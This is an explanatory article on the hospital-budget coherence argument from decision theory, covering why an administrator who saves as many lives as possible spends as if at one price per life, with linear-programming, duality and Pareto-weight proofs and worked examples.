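# The Hospital-Budget Argument: When Efficient Spending Implies Consistent Values

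## What is the hospital-budget argument?

The hospital-budget argument comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they should choose. An administrator has a fixed sum to spend and wants to save as many lives as possible. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, the administrator's choices must fit a single price per life, with projects funded if they cost less than that per life saved and rejected if they cost more. A second version covers administrators who value some patients more than others, and concludes that their choices must fit a single set of relative values. Most people who know the example met it in discussions of artificial intelligence, where writers use it to argue that a capable agent will behave as if it had consistent goals. The mathematics is older and comes from public economics, statistics and the theory of choice.

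### Robert's budget

The usual version of the argument comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100,000,000 and a long list of ways to spend it. Yudkowsky gives three entries from the list. The last column shows the cost of each entry divided by the number of lives it saves.

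| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene when they insert central lines | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| A new dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,333 |
| A liver transplant for Johnny, aged five | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

A life saved by the transplant costs thirty times as much as one saved by the dialysis machine, and ten thousand times as much as one saved by the training.

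Suppose that Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine. If he did the reverse, Johnny would die and three dialysis patients would live. The hospital would save two more lives and have $900,000 left over for the rest of the list. Anyone who prefers saving three lives to saving one, and who sees that saving the three costs less, can tell that the first plan is wasteful without deciding what a life is worth.

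The same two decisions also imply inconsistent prices for a life. Paying $1,000,000 for Johnny's liver makes sense only if Robert would spend at least that much to save a life, but refusing the machine makes sense only if he would spend no more than about $33,333. No price meets both conditions. If he instead buys the machine and refuses the transplant, any price between $33,333 and $1,000,000 is consistent with his choices. In this small case, the plan that fits no price is also the one that saves fewer lives than the same money could, and the argument generalises this connection to the whole budget.

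### One price per life

A plan is a complete list of which projects Robert funds and how much of each. The price per life is the cut-off that separates the projects he funds from the ones he rejects. In its first form, the general claim is that if Robert's plan saves as many lives as his budget allows, some price per life fits the entire plan. In Yudkowsky's example, the price is $500,000, and an observer finds that Robert took every option that saved lives for less than that and rejected every option that cost more per life. It follows that if no price fits, Robert could save more people by moving the same money around. Showing that this holds for a long list of projects, and not only for two, takes a short proof.

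Robert puts a price on lives because his budget is limited, not because he values money. Yudkowsky supposes from the start that Robert does not care about money "even a tiny bit" and wants only to save lives. A dollar that goes to one project cannot go to another, so each dollar has an opportunity cost, which is the lives it would have saved in its best alternative use. Dollars are interchangeable, so this cost is the same for every dollar. If Robert's cut-off is $500,000, then roughly one life goes unsaved in one ward for every half a million dollars spent in another. It does not mean that he would accept $500,000 to let somebody die. With a larger budget, he would fund more expensive projects further down the list, and his cut-off would rise even though his attitude to human life had not changed.

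The claim is also about Robert's behaviour, not his thoughts. Yudkowsky imagines that Robert accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his conduct equally well, and there is no fact about which is really his. He may never have considered a number, perhaps because he finds it taboo to put a dollar value on a life. He may just rearrange the projects until he can see no way to save anyone else. If he does this well enough, he ends up with a plan that choosing by a price would also have produced. The conclusion is therefore weaker than it may sound, since it attributes no beliefs or motives to Robert beyond the wish to save lives. It is also harder to escape, because an administrator who says he refuses to price lives may still spend in a way that fits a price.

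### Several kinds of patient

So far every life has counted the same, which many people would reject. Yudkowsky considers a version of Robert who thinks a 10-year-old's life is worth five times a 70-year-old's. This Robert will move $100,000 from a project that saves eight old people to one that saves two children. This saves six fewer lives, so he is no longer saving as many lives as possible, and the first form of the claim does not apply to him.

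Suppose that in another department Robert gives up one child to save two 70-year-olds. His first decision implies that a child counts for at least four 70-year-olds, and his second that a child counts for at most two. If he makes the second kind of swap twice, he gives back both of the children he gained and recovers only four of the eight 70-year-olds he gave up. The hospital then saves the same number of children as if he had changed nothing, but four fewer 70-year-olds, which is a loss however one weighs the young against the old.

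Economists call a plan dominated if another affordable plan does better on at least one valued good and no worse on the rest. A plan is Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no affordable plan dominates it. In the first version of the hospital story, the only good is lives saved, so a Pareto-optimal plan is one that saves the most lives. With two or more goods, such as lives saved in each age group, there are usually many Pareto-optimal plans. Some save more children and others save more old people, and the definition does not rank them.

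In its second form, the claim is that if Robert's plan is Pareto-optimal, his choices fit a single set of relative values, or weights, for the different kinds of patient. If no weights fit, he could have saved more people in some group without saving fewer in any other. The argument doesn't establish which weights he should use. He might weight everyone equally, or count a 50-year-old as a third of a 10-year-old. His spending might even imply that girls count for more than boys of the same age. Most people would find that objectionable, but their objection would have to be moral, because a plan built on those weights need not waste anything.

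Yudkowsky makes the same point with fruit, which is less distracting. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. If she hadn't traded, she would have three more apples and the same number of oranges. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, but her later trades make sense only if it is worth at most two.

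This example assumes that Alice wants more apples and oranges. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* noticed that her trades all make sense if she dislikes fruit. If each apple scores minus two and each orange minus seven, her holdings go from −23 to −21, then to −18, then to −17, so every trade leaves her better off. The trades alone therefore don't show that she did anything wrong. When the goal is saving lives, the assumption that more is better is hardly controversial, but in other applications someone has to check it.

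### Utility functions and coherence arguments

Once we have weights that fit Robert's choices, we can use them to score each plan, with five points for every 10-year-old it saves and one point for every 70-year-old. Saving two children instead of eight 70-year-olds raises the score from eight to ten, so Robert makes that swap. Saving two 70-year-olds instead of one child would lower the score from five to two, so he declines. A rule like this is called a utility function. It gives each outcome a number so that the agent chooses the outcome with the highest number. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every score would leave Robert's choices unchanged. The function summarizes how he trades one good against another, and it doesn't have to represent anything he pursues apart from the patients themselves.

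The hospital-budget argument is one of a family called coherence arguments. These are meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of values must be giving up something it wants for nothing. Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the starting point as the idea that, whatever you care about, you do best to give those things consistent numerical values and maximise. Incoherence in these arguments is supposed to lead to a loss that the agent itself would recognise, whereas in ordinary speech an incoherent person is confused or contradicts himself.

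The best-known argument in this family concerns circular preferences. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and then mushroom for free, ending up with the slice he started with and a penny less. This shows at most that an agent should be able to rank its options from best to worst. The hospital-budget argument, which involves dividing one limited budget rather than making a sequence of swaps, is meant to support a stronger conclusion, about the rates at which the agent trades one good for another.

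### Where the example comes from

Robert and Johnny first appeared in a vignette about a child's transplant, used in an experiment by Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000). Their paper, *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people respond when someone weighs a sacred value against money. In the version that Yudkowsky quotes, the alternative to saving Johnny is a vague set of "other hospital needs", such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. Yudkowsky added the budget and the competing projects, with the number of lives each would save, so his readers weigh Johnny's life against other patients' lives rather than against money.

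He also simplifies the case in two ways. He leaves out doctors because their number depends mostly on regulation and medical school places, so a hospital that outbids another for a surgeon doesn't save any additional lives overall. He also sets aside the fact that paying for livers is illegal.

In an earlier version, from a talk on 5 May 2016, Yudkowsky (2016, *AI Alignment*) gave the administrator only $1.2 million to divide among options including a $1 million transplant, $500,000 of upkeep for an MRI scanner, a $400,000 anaesthetic monitor and $200,000 of surgical tools. The slide doesn't give the number of lives each would save, but it already includes the conclusion that if no rearrangement saves more lives, the hospital is spending some fixed amount per life. However, the transplant takes five-sixths of this budget, so the decision about it largely determines the rest. The later version's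 $100,000,000 budget suits the argument better because no item on the short list takes more than a hundredth of it.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2017 for Arbital, a website whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia but discontinued it the same year. Arbital later became slow and unreliable, and a helper copied the essay, with Yudkowsky's approval, to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Coherence Arguments*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, dates the copy to 12 May 2019 and lists it among many replies and rejoinders, most of them about what such arguments imply for AI. Arbital's remaining public pages were moved to LessWrong in 2025, as the LessWrong team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

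The essay is an introduction for beginners, and its author is frank about its standard of rigour. In the hospital passage he calls his conclusion a theorem. In a footnote to a later passage, on probability, he takes this back, and writes that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Mathematicians, he adds, would not count any of it as proof. For the hospital this is too modest in one respect, since the claim about prices does have a proof, and not a difficult one. But the proof goes through only when certain conditions hold, and the essay mentions some of them as caveats and leaves others unstated. The main ones are these:

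- Robert wants only the benefits that the projects deliver, and more of each benefit is always better. For the single price, he must also count every life equally.
- He can fund part of a project and get the same part of its benefit, or else each project is small beside the budget.
- A project saves the same number of lives whatever else he funds. A second dialysis machine is no use if the first has already treated everyone who needed one.
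- All the money comes out of one budget, and we judge his decisions together as a single plan.
- He knows what each project will achieve. The hundred lives from the nurse training are already an expected figure, an average over what might happen.
- He has no objection to the exchange itself, and will let one patient die if the money saves more people elsewhere.

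## Why does saving the most lives imply one price per life?

Suppose that all of these conditions hold, that Robert can fund any fraction of a project, and that he can't afford everything on his list. We can then prove the claim about prices in two short ways. The first is to consider moving a dollar from one project to another. The second is to treat the whole budget as a single optimisation problem, which takes more notation but also lets us work out what the price measures.

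### Moving a dollar

Suppose Robert has put money into one project while another, which costs less per life saved, could still use more. He would save more lives for the same money by moving a dollar from the first to the second. For example, moving $1,000 from Johnny's transplant to the dialysis machine gives up a thousandth of a life and gains three hundredths of one. This proof assumes that projects are divisible and can fail when they aren't, since a thousandth of a transplant saves no one.

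If Robert's plan already saves as many lives as possible, it can't contain a pair like this. Every project he has funded, in whole or in part, must cost no more per life than any project he could still expand.

That result compares two projects at a time, and we want one price for the entire list. It implies that the highest cost per life among the projects Robert funded is no higher than the lowest among those he hasn't funded in full. We can therefore pick a price that lies between these two costs or equals one of them. Everything Robert funded costs that price or less per life, and everything he turned down costs that price or more, so a single price fits all of his decisions.

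A partly funded project counts on both sides, because he has put money into it and could put in more. The price must therefore equal that project's cost per life. If he partly funds two projects, they must cost the same per life, or he could save more lives by moving money between them. Apart from ties, a best plan therefore has at most one partly funded project. It also spends the whole budget, since a spare dollar could always save some fraction of a life.

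### The budget as a linear programme

Economists often turn the cut-off upside down and count lives per dollar instead of dollars per life. Suppose that project i saves bᵢ lives and costs cᵢ dollars if Robert funds it in full, and let xᵢ be the fraction of it that he funds. With n projects and a budget of B dollars, his problem is to

maximise b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B, with every xᵢ between 0 and 1.

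This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the total to maximise and the limits on it are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, put a government agency's choice of projects in this form. The best plan, they note, always follows a rule based on one number, λ, which they call the critical ratio:

- If bᵢ/cᵢ is greater than λ, fund the project in full.
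- If bᵢ/cᵢ is less than λ, don't fund it.
- If bᵢ/cᵢ equals λ, fund whatever fraction uses up the money.

The price per life is 1/λ. A critical ratio of two lives per million dollars, for example, is a price of $500,000 per life.

To find λ, Robert can rank his projects by lives per dollar and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The critical ratio is the lives per dollar of the project he has reached at that point. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Group-Based Resource Allocation Model for the Fractional Knapsack Problem*, calls this Dantzig's greedy rule, after the mathematician George Dantzig, and proves that a plan is optimal if and only if it has such a cut-off. Culyer (2015), in *Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds in Health Care*, illustrates the rule with a long bookshelf. Each treatment is a book whose height is the health it yields per dollar and whose thickness is its cost, and the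 tallest books are on the left. A health service buys from the left until it has spent its budget. A book's height times its thickness is the total health it provides, so the service would lose health if it swapped a book it had bought for a shorter one of the same thickness further along.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser illustrate the rule with five projects and a budget of 70, all without units. If we read the benefits as lives and the costs as millions of dollars, the example becomes a small version of Robert's problem.

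| Project | Lives saved if funded in full | Cost ($ millions) | Lives per $ million | Fraction funded | Lives saved under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 2/3 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 1 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The plan funds project 4 first, for $10 million, and then project 3, for $40 million. The remaining $20 million pays for two thirds of project 2, and the plan saves 180 lives in all. Because the money runs out partway through project 2, the critical ratio is 2 lives per million dollars, and the price is $500,000 per life. Project 2 saves more lives than project 4, but project 4 is funded first because it costs so much less that it saves more lives per dollar.

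The main result of the 1973 paper is that choosing public projects has the same mathematical structure as dividing goods between two people and testing a statistical hypothesis. The numbers in the table first appear as the values that two people, A and B, place on five goods. The aim is to please A as much as possible while leaving B with at least 70, half of the 140 that the whole bundle is worth to him. The solution gives A goods 3 and 4 and a two-thirds chance of winning good 2 in a lottery, and A's total is again 180. (For public projects, the paper rules out lotteries as inappropriate and assumes divisible projects instead.) This version involves no money, but there is still a critical ratio, because B must do without whatever A takes.

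### From the price back to the plan

The argument also works in reverse, from a price to a best plan, even if projects can't be divided. Suppose Robert has spent his whole budget, and there is a single price per life such that he fully funded every project that costs less per life saved and refused every project that costs more. Then no other plan he can afford saves more lives.

We can prove this by subtracting λ lives from each project's benefit for every dollar it uses. Project i then has a net value of bᵢ − λcᵢ, which is positive if its ratio is above λ and negative if its ratio is below. Robert has funded every project with positive net value and none with negative net value, so no other plan can have a higher total net value. The number of lives a plan saves is its total net value plus λ times its spending. Robert has spent the whole budget, B, so no other plan can spend more, and therefore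 none can save more lives.

With λ equal to 2, the five projects have net values of −20, 0, 20, 20 and −50. The best plan has a net value of 40 and a charge of 140, which add up to its 180 lives. Funding projects 2 and 3 in full also costs $70 million but saves only 160 lives, because it leaves out project 4, which has a net value of 20.

This proof doesn't require fractions, so it also holds if Robert has to take each project whole or leave it. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved a much more general version, in which the options can form any set and there can be several limited resources, each with its own price. If a plan maximises benefit minus the charge for resources, then no plan that uses the same resources or less does better. Everett added that the method isn't guaranteed to find a solution, and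 Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, observe that for many practical problems no suitable prices exist. So a price that fits is enough to prove that a plan is optimal for the resources it uses, but when projects come whole, the best plan may have no such price.

The condition that Robert spends his budget matters too. If he had $70 million, set his price at about $333,000 per life and funded only project 4, his choices would be consistent, but he would save 40 lives when he could have saved 180. Everett's result shows that 40 is the most lives he could have saved with the $10 million he spent. Consistent prices rule out waste in how Robert divides the money he spends, but they don't rule out the waste of leaving money unspent.

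We can also use the net values to measure how much an inconsistent plan loses. Suppose the best plan's price is $500,000 per life, and Robert departs from it only by buying Johnny's transplant and refusing the dialysis machine, taking the extra $900,000 from a project right at the cut-off. The transplant saves one life with money that would have saved two elsewhere, so buying it loses one. The machine would have saved three lives with money that saves 0.2 elsewhere, so refusing it loses 2.8. Together the two decisions lose 3.8 lives. A direct count gives the same total, since reversing them would save two more patients and release $900,000, enough to save another 1.8. Mistakes near the cut-off do much less harm. If Robert funds a project at $510,000 per life when he should have stopped at $500,000, he wastes about two per cent of what he spends on it.

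### The dual problem and the shadow price

Net values also put a ceiling on the number of lives any affordable plan can save. For any λ, whether or not it fits a plan, the ceiling is the sum of the positive net values plus λB. In the five-project example, the ceiling is 190 lives when λ is 1, 180 when λ is 2, and 220 when λ is 3. Every other λ gives a ceiling above 180.

Finding the λ with the lowest ceiling is itself a linear programme, called the dual of the original one, and λ is a dual variable. Stanford's *Duality* (2025), a set of lecture slides, states the strong duality theorem in general form: if a linear programme has a best solution, then so does its dual, and the two best solutions have the same value. Robert can therefore always reach the lowest ceiling. The theorem also gives the second proof that a best plan has a price. At the λ that produces the lowest ceiling, a plan that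 reaches the ceiling must collect every positive net value and avoid every negative one, so it funds and rejects exactly as the critical-ratio rule requires.

*Duality in Linear Programming*, a textbook chapter by McCarl and Spreen (2020), interprets the dual economically. In this interpretation, an outsider wants to buy a producer's resources for as little as possible, but must offer at least as much as the producer could earn by using them. Robert's resources are his money and the opportunity to carry out each project once. Measured in lives, a fair offer for the $70 million is 140. The opportunities to carry out projects 3 and 4 are worth another 20 each, and the other three are worth nothing at the margin. The offer totals 180 lives, which is exactly how many Robert could save by using the resources himself.

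In this interpretation, λ is the shadow price of money, the extra benefit that one more unit of budget would buy under the best plan. If Robert had $71 million, he would put the additional million into project 2 and save two more people, and with $69 million he would save two fewer. Economists call it a shadow price because no market sets it, and it depends only on the list of projects and the size of the budget. It is positive only if money is scarce. If Robert had funded every project and still had money left, an extra dollar would save nobody, so its shadow price would be zero.

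Weinstein and Zeckhauser offer another interpretation of λ. If Robert had no budget limit but valued unspent money at λ lives per dollar, he would fund every project with positive net value and refuse every one with negative net value, as he already does. At two lives per million dollars, he would be indifferent to how much of project 2 he funded, but the best plan would still be among his favourites. This is the precise sense in which Robert behaves as if he were trading lives against dollars. A man with $70 million who cares only about lives can make the same choices as a man with unlimited funds who values saving a life at $500,000, so we can't tell the two apart from their choices alone.

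### Why the price is often a range

The proof shows only that at least one price fits. The five-project example gives a single price because the money runs out in the middle of project 2. If it had run out exactly at the end of a project, many prices would have fitted. With a budget of $50 million, for example, Robert funds projects 4 and 3 in full and nothing else. The most expensive lives he saves cost $400,000 each, and the cheapest of those he doesn't save would have cost $500,000 each, so any price from $400,000 to $500,000 fits. The gap between $500,000 and $600,000 in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* arises in the same way.

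Both ends of the range are correct shadow prices of money, 2.5 lives per million for a budget cut and two for an increase. If Robert had $50 million and lost a million, he would have to take it from project 3 and would save 2.5 fewer lives. If he gained a million, he would spend it on project 2 and save only two more. Similarly, in a small example from McCarl and Spreen, the shadow price of one limit can be either 0 or 2, because relaxing the limit by one unit gains nothing while tightening it by one unit loses two.

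The range can therefore matter when a new proposal arrives. Suppose the most expensive project Robert funds costs $500,000 per life, the cheapest one he rejected costs $600,000, and someone proposes a small new project at $550,000 per life. If he has to pay for it out of his existing budget, he should refuse, because the money would come from a project that saves lives at $500,000 or less. If a donor gives him extra unrestricted money, he should accept, because his next-best use for it costs $600,000 per life. His earlier choices are consistent with a price on either side of $550,000, so whether he should fund the new project depends on where the money comes from. This is rarely a problem on a long list with many small projects, since the gap between the last project he funds and the first he rejects will usually be narrow.

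### Why the price moves

In the five-project example, Robert's price rises with his budget as follows.

| Budget ($ millions) | Project that gets the next dollar | Lives saved per extra $ million | Price per life | Most lives saved, at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 4 | $250,000 | 40 |
| 10 to 50 | 3 | 2.5 | $400,000 | 140 |
| 50 to 80 | 2 | 2 | $500,000 | 200 |
| 80 to 100 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 220 |
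| 100 to 140 | 5 | 0.75 | about $1,333,000 | 250 |

Chakraborty proves that as the budget grows, the number of lives saved under the best plan rises in straight segments, each no steeper than the one before. The slope of each segment is the shadow price, so the shadow price falls in steps and the price per life rises in steps. Halving the budget from $140 million to $70 million reduces the number of lives saved by only 28 per cent, because Robert gives up the least effective projects.

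Whoever sets the budget therefore also sets the price, and vice versa, as Culyer points out. Phelps and Madhavan (2018), in *Resource allocation in decision support frameworks*, imagine a health system that announces a cut-off of $100,000 per unit of health but can afford only treatments that cost up to $80,000 per unit, and conclude that $80,000 is the figure that matters.

The price can also change while the budget stays the same. Simoens (2010), in *Health Economic Assessment*, points out that new medicines come onto the market and old ones leave it, so the list differs from year to year. He also argues that the cut-off cost will fall if a health system becomes more productive, for instance by switching to cheaper generic drugs, but that isn't always true. Suppose a generic drug halves the cost of project 3, from $40 million to $20 million. With a budget of $70 million, Robert can now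 fund projects 2, 3 and 4 in full and spend the remaining $10 million on project 1. He saves 210 lives instead of 180, but his cut-off rises from $500,000 to $1,000,000 per life, because the savings pay for treatments he previously couldn't afford. The cut-off does fall if the improvement is in the project that sets it. Without the generic, if project 2 saved 72 lives instead of 60 for the same cost, the cut-off would drop to about $417,000.

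Individual funding decisions can be much less stable than the price per life. Chakraborty gives the case of two projects with equal benefits and almost equal costs, and a budget just big enough for the cheaper one. Suppose each project saves one life, one costs $1,000,000 and the other $1,000,001, and Robert has $1,000,000. He should spend it all on the first. If the two costs change places, he should spend it all on the second, although the lives saved and the price per life stay the same. An observer who saw him switch from one group of patients to another the next year might suspect him of inconsistency, but he would have applied the same rule to slightly different costs.

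### Lives forgone

Imagine two hospitals with the same five projects to choose from, one with a budget of $40 million and the other with $90 million. Both save as many lives as they can. The first hospital's price is $400,000 per life and the second's is $1,000,000. If the administrators exchanged budgets, they would also exchange prices, so the difference doesn't show that the second administrator values her patients two and a half times as highly.

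The price carries some information about how much the people who set the budget were willing to spend on hospitals instead of schools or private consumption. Culyer notes that one can regard the cut-off as a sign of a community's collective willingness to pay for health, expressed through the size of its health budget. Robert took the budget as given, so we can't infer his own view of what a life is worth from a price that somebody else's decision largely fixed.

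For Robert, the price measures opportunity cost, which Culyer concludes is a quantity of health, not a sum of money. At $500,000 per life, a new $3 million programme has to save at least six people to justify its funding, because taking $3 million from project 2 would mean six fewer lives saved.

That calculation works only for changes too small to affect the price. Suppose the new programme costs $30 million. Only $20 million can come from project 2, which would then save 40 fewer people. The other $10 million has to come from project 3, which would save 25 fewer. The programme must therefore save at least 65 people, five more than the 60 an administrator would get by dividing its cost by $500,000.

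## What if some patients count for more than others?

If Robert thinks that a child's life counts for more than an old person's, we can no longer rank his plans by the number of lives saved. We can only test whether a plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no affordable alternative saves more people in one group without saving fewer in another. Yudkowsky's fruit trader, Alice, fails the same test when her trades take her from eight apples and one orange to five apples and one orange. Robert can make equally inconsistent trades between patients and still pass, unless he can divide or repeat those trades.

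### Trades at conflicting rates

Alice's trades conflict before they do her any definite harm. She gives eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, which leaves her with two apples and two oranges. No relative value of an orange fits both trades, but she has one more orange and six fewer apples than she started with, and someone who loves oranges might be happy with that. She is worse off by any standard only after her last trade, when she gives the extra orange for three apples.

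Robert's trades have the same numbers as Alice's first two. In one department he gives up eight old people to save two children, and in another he gives up one child to save two old people. He can make both trades, either one, or neither.

| Trades that Robert makes | Change in children saved | Change in old people saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Eight old people for two children | +2 | −8 |
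| One child for two old people | −1 | +2 |
| Both | +1 | −6 |

None of the other rows beats the last one. Making neither trade saves six more old people but one fewer child than making both, and if Robert cares enough about children, he could reasonably prefer to make both. So his plan isn't dominated, although no single value of a child relative to an old person is consistent with it.

Now suppose Robert can make half of the larger trade, giving up four old people to save one more child. Making both trades in full is then a dominated plan, because it saves the same number of children as the half trade alone and two fewer old people. Making the larger trade once and the smaller trade twice is worse than making no trades, because it saves four fewer old people and no extra children.

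*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* leaves this condition out. It concludes that if no relative values fit a trader's exchanges, some other strategy would have left her with more fruit. For Alice's first two trades, this is true only if she can divide them. She could then have given four apples for one orange and ended up with four apples and two oranges instead of two of each.

### A budget for two groups

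Instead of halving, the general theorem assumes that the set of attainable outcomes is convex, meaning that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. Divisible projects guarantee this. If Robert can afford two plans, he can also afford a third that funds each project at the average of its levels in the two, because the third plan costs the average of their costs. In each group, it saves the average of the numbers that the two plans save.

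Suppose that Robert has $10 million and three divisible projects.

| Project | Cost ($ millions) | Children saved | Old people saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's ward | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Cardiac ward | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Infection control | 5 | 15 | 30 |

We can draw his options on a chart, with children saved on the horizontal axis and old people saved on the vertical. The attainable outcomes fill a region in the bottom left corner. Its outer edge starts at 80 old people and no children, where all the money goes to the cardiac ward. It then runs down in three straight segments, through 15 children and 70 old people, then 35 children and 30 old people, to 40 children and no old people. Each segment is steeper than the one before, so the edge bulges outwards.

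Every outcome on this edge is Pareto-optimal. At any outcome inside it, Robert could save more patients in one group without saving fewer in the other. For example, if he splits his money equally between the two wards, he saves 20 children and 40 old people. If he instead funded infection control in full and put $3.75 million into the children's ward and $1.25 million into the cardiac ward, he would save 30 children and the same number of old people.

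### Why a Pareto-optimal plan has weights

Suppose that there are k groups of patients, and that a plan saves v₁ people in the first group, v₂ in the second, and so on up to vₖ. The theorem is as follows. If the attainable outcomes form a convex set and Robert's plan is Pareto-optimal, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and not all of them zero, such that no affordable plan has a higher score than his on

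w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ.

To see why, mark Robert's outcome on the chart at, say, 35 children and 30 old people. The outcomes that save more people in both groups fill the quadrant above it and to its right. Because his plan is Pareto-optimal, none of them is attainable, so the quadrant and the attainable region share no points. Both are convex, and whenever two convex sets share no points, we can draw a straight line with one set on each side. (With three groups the line becomes a plane, and with more, a hyperplane, its higher-dimensional equivalent.) This is the separating hyperplane theorem, which *Pareto Optimality and Planner's Problem* (2018), a lecture for economics students, credits to the mathematician Hermann Minkowski.

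The line must pass through Robert's outcome, which is both in the attainable region and at the corner of the quadrant. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant, so it must slope downwards or be horizontal or vertical. Its slope gives the weights. A line that falls by five old people for every extra child joins outcomes that score the same when a child counts as much as five old people. Robert's outcome then scores 205 (five points for each of the 35 children and one for each of the 30 old people). Every attainable outcome lies on or below the line, so none scores higher.

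The separating hyperplane theorem has a neat proof when the two convex sets are closed, bounded and some distance apart. We take the closest pair of points, one from each set, and draw a line at right angles through the midpoint of the segment joining them. This line separates the sets. If one set reached across it, we could move from that set's closest point a little way towards the part that had crossed, and convexity would keep us inside the set. That would bring us nearer to the other set, which is impossible because we started from the closest pair.

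Robert's two sets touch at a corner, so separating them takes an extra step. In *Proof of fungibility theorem*, Stiennon (2013) shrinks both sets until they no longer touch, separates them with a hyperplane, and lets them grow back, with a new separating hyperplane at each size. These hyperplanes have a limit, which separates the original sets. The proof covers any finite number of goods but doesn't show that a Pareto-optimal plan exists. One does exist if the attainable set is closed and bounded, as it is when Robert has a finite budget and a finite list of projects.

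No weight can be negative with more than two groups either, and the reason is the same, though it is harder to see. If old people had a negative weight, we could start with an outcome that beats Robert's in every group and keep adding old people who survive. The outcome would still beat his in every group, but its score would fall without limit and end up below his, on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) use a mirror image of this step in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. They add to the attainable set every outcome that is worse than an attainable one, which doesn't change which outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and show that a negative weight would let scores in the larger set rise without limit.

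The other direction, from weights to a Pareto-optimal plan, is much easier to prove. If Robert's plan has the highest score under weights that are all positive, no other plan dominates it, because a plan that saved more people in one group and no fewer in the others would score higher. This proof doesn't need convexity, so it also holds for projects that Robert must fund fully or not at all.

### One funding rule for every group

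Once we have the weights, the critical-ratio rule applies as before, with the weighted number of people a project saves in place of the number of lives. For some λ, the same for every project, Robert funds project i in full if w₁bᵢ₁ + … + wₖbᵢₖ is greater than λcᵢ and refuses it if the sum is less, where cᵢ is the project's cost and bᵢⱼ is the number of people it saves in group j.

Suppose saving an old person scores one point and saving a child scores five. Infection control then earns 21 points per million dollars, the children's ward 20 and the cardiac ward 8. Robert therefore pays for infection control and spends the remaining $5 million on half of the children's ward. This saves the 35 children and 30 old people shown on the chart. The money runs out partway through the children's ward, so λ is 20 points per million dollars, or $50,000 per point. He behaves as if he would pay up to $250,000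 to save a child and up to $50,000 to save an old person. At those prices, infection control is worth $5.25 million and costs $5 million, while the cardiac ward is worth $4 million and costs $10 million.

Robert now has a separate price per life for each group instead of a single price for every life, and the weights set the ratios between these prices. All his decisions, including those about mixed groups, have to fit the same weights. Yudkowsky illustrates this with four kinds of fruit. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2, a plum 0.5 and a strawberry 0.1, Alice should trade four strawberries for a plum, since she would gain 0.1, but refuse to trade forty strawberries for an orange and an apple, since she would lose 1.

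Different weights lead to different plans for the same three projects.

| Number of old people a child counts for | Best plan | Children saved | Old people saved | Total lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2/3 | Cardiac ward | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 2/3 to 2 | Infection control and half of the cardiac ward | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| 2 to 6 | Infection control and half of the children's ward | 35 | 30 | 65 |
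| More than 6 | Children's ward | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Someone who sees only Robert's plan can usually infer only a range for how many old people he counts as equal to one child. If he saves 35 children and 30 old people, he might count a child as three old people or as five. But a plan partway along one of the straight segments implies an exact value. Suppose Robert pays for infection control and, to be even-handed, divides the remaining $5 million equally between the two wards. He saves 25 children and 50 old people, which fits only if he counts a child as exactly two old people. He may feel that he has avoided choosing between the young and the old, but he could have moved money in either direction, trading one child for every two old people, and he decided not to.

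This also changes how many projects he can sensibly fund in part. When all lives count equally, a best plan partly funds at most one project, apart from ties. With two groups it can partly fund two, because the right weight will put both at the cut-off. A third project would be at the cut-off only by coincidence. If Robert serves two groups and funds a fraction of each of a dozen divisible projects, he could almost certainly save more lives with the same budget.

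The theorem doesn't favour any row of the table. Counting everyone equally leads to the second row, which saves the most people, but Robert's plan would also be Pareto-optimal if he funded only the children's ward and let every old person die. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes the view that all lives have equal value as utilitarianism, a philosophy that doesn't follow from coherence.

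### Weights of zero

The theorem allows some weights to be zero, and sometimes no positive weight will fit. Suppose that Robert can save 100 children and 20 old people, because the 20 need a ward that is no use to children. To save any more old people he has to take resources away from the children, and the cost starts small and grows. Saving m more old people costs m²/100 children, so the first ten cost one child and the next ten cost three. (These are expected numbers, so they can be fractions.)

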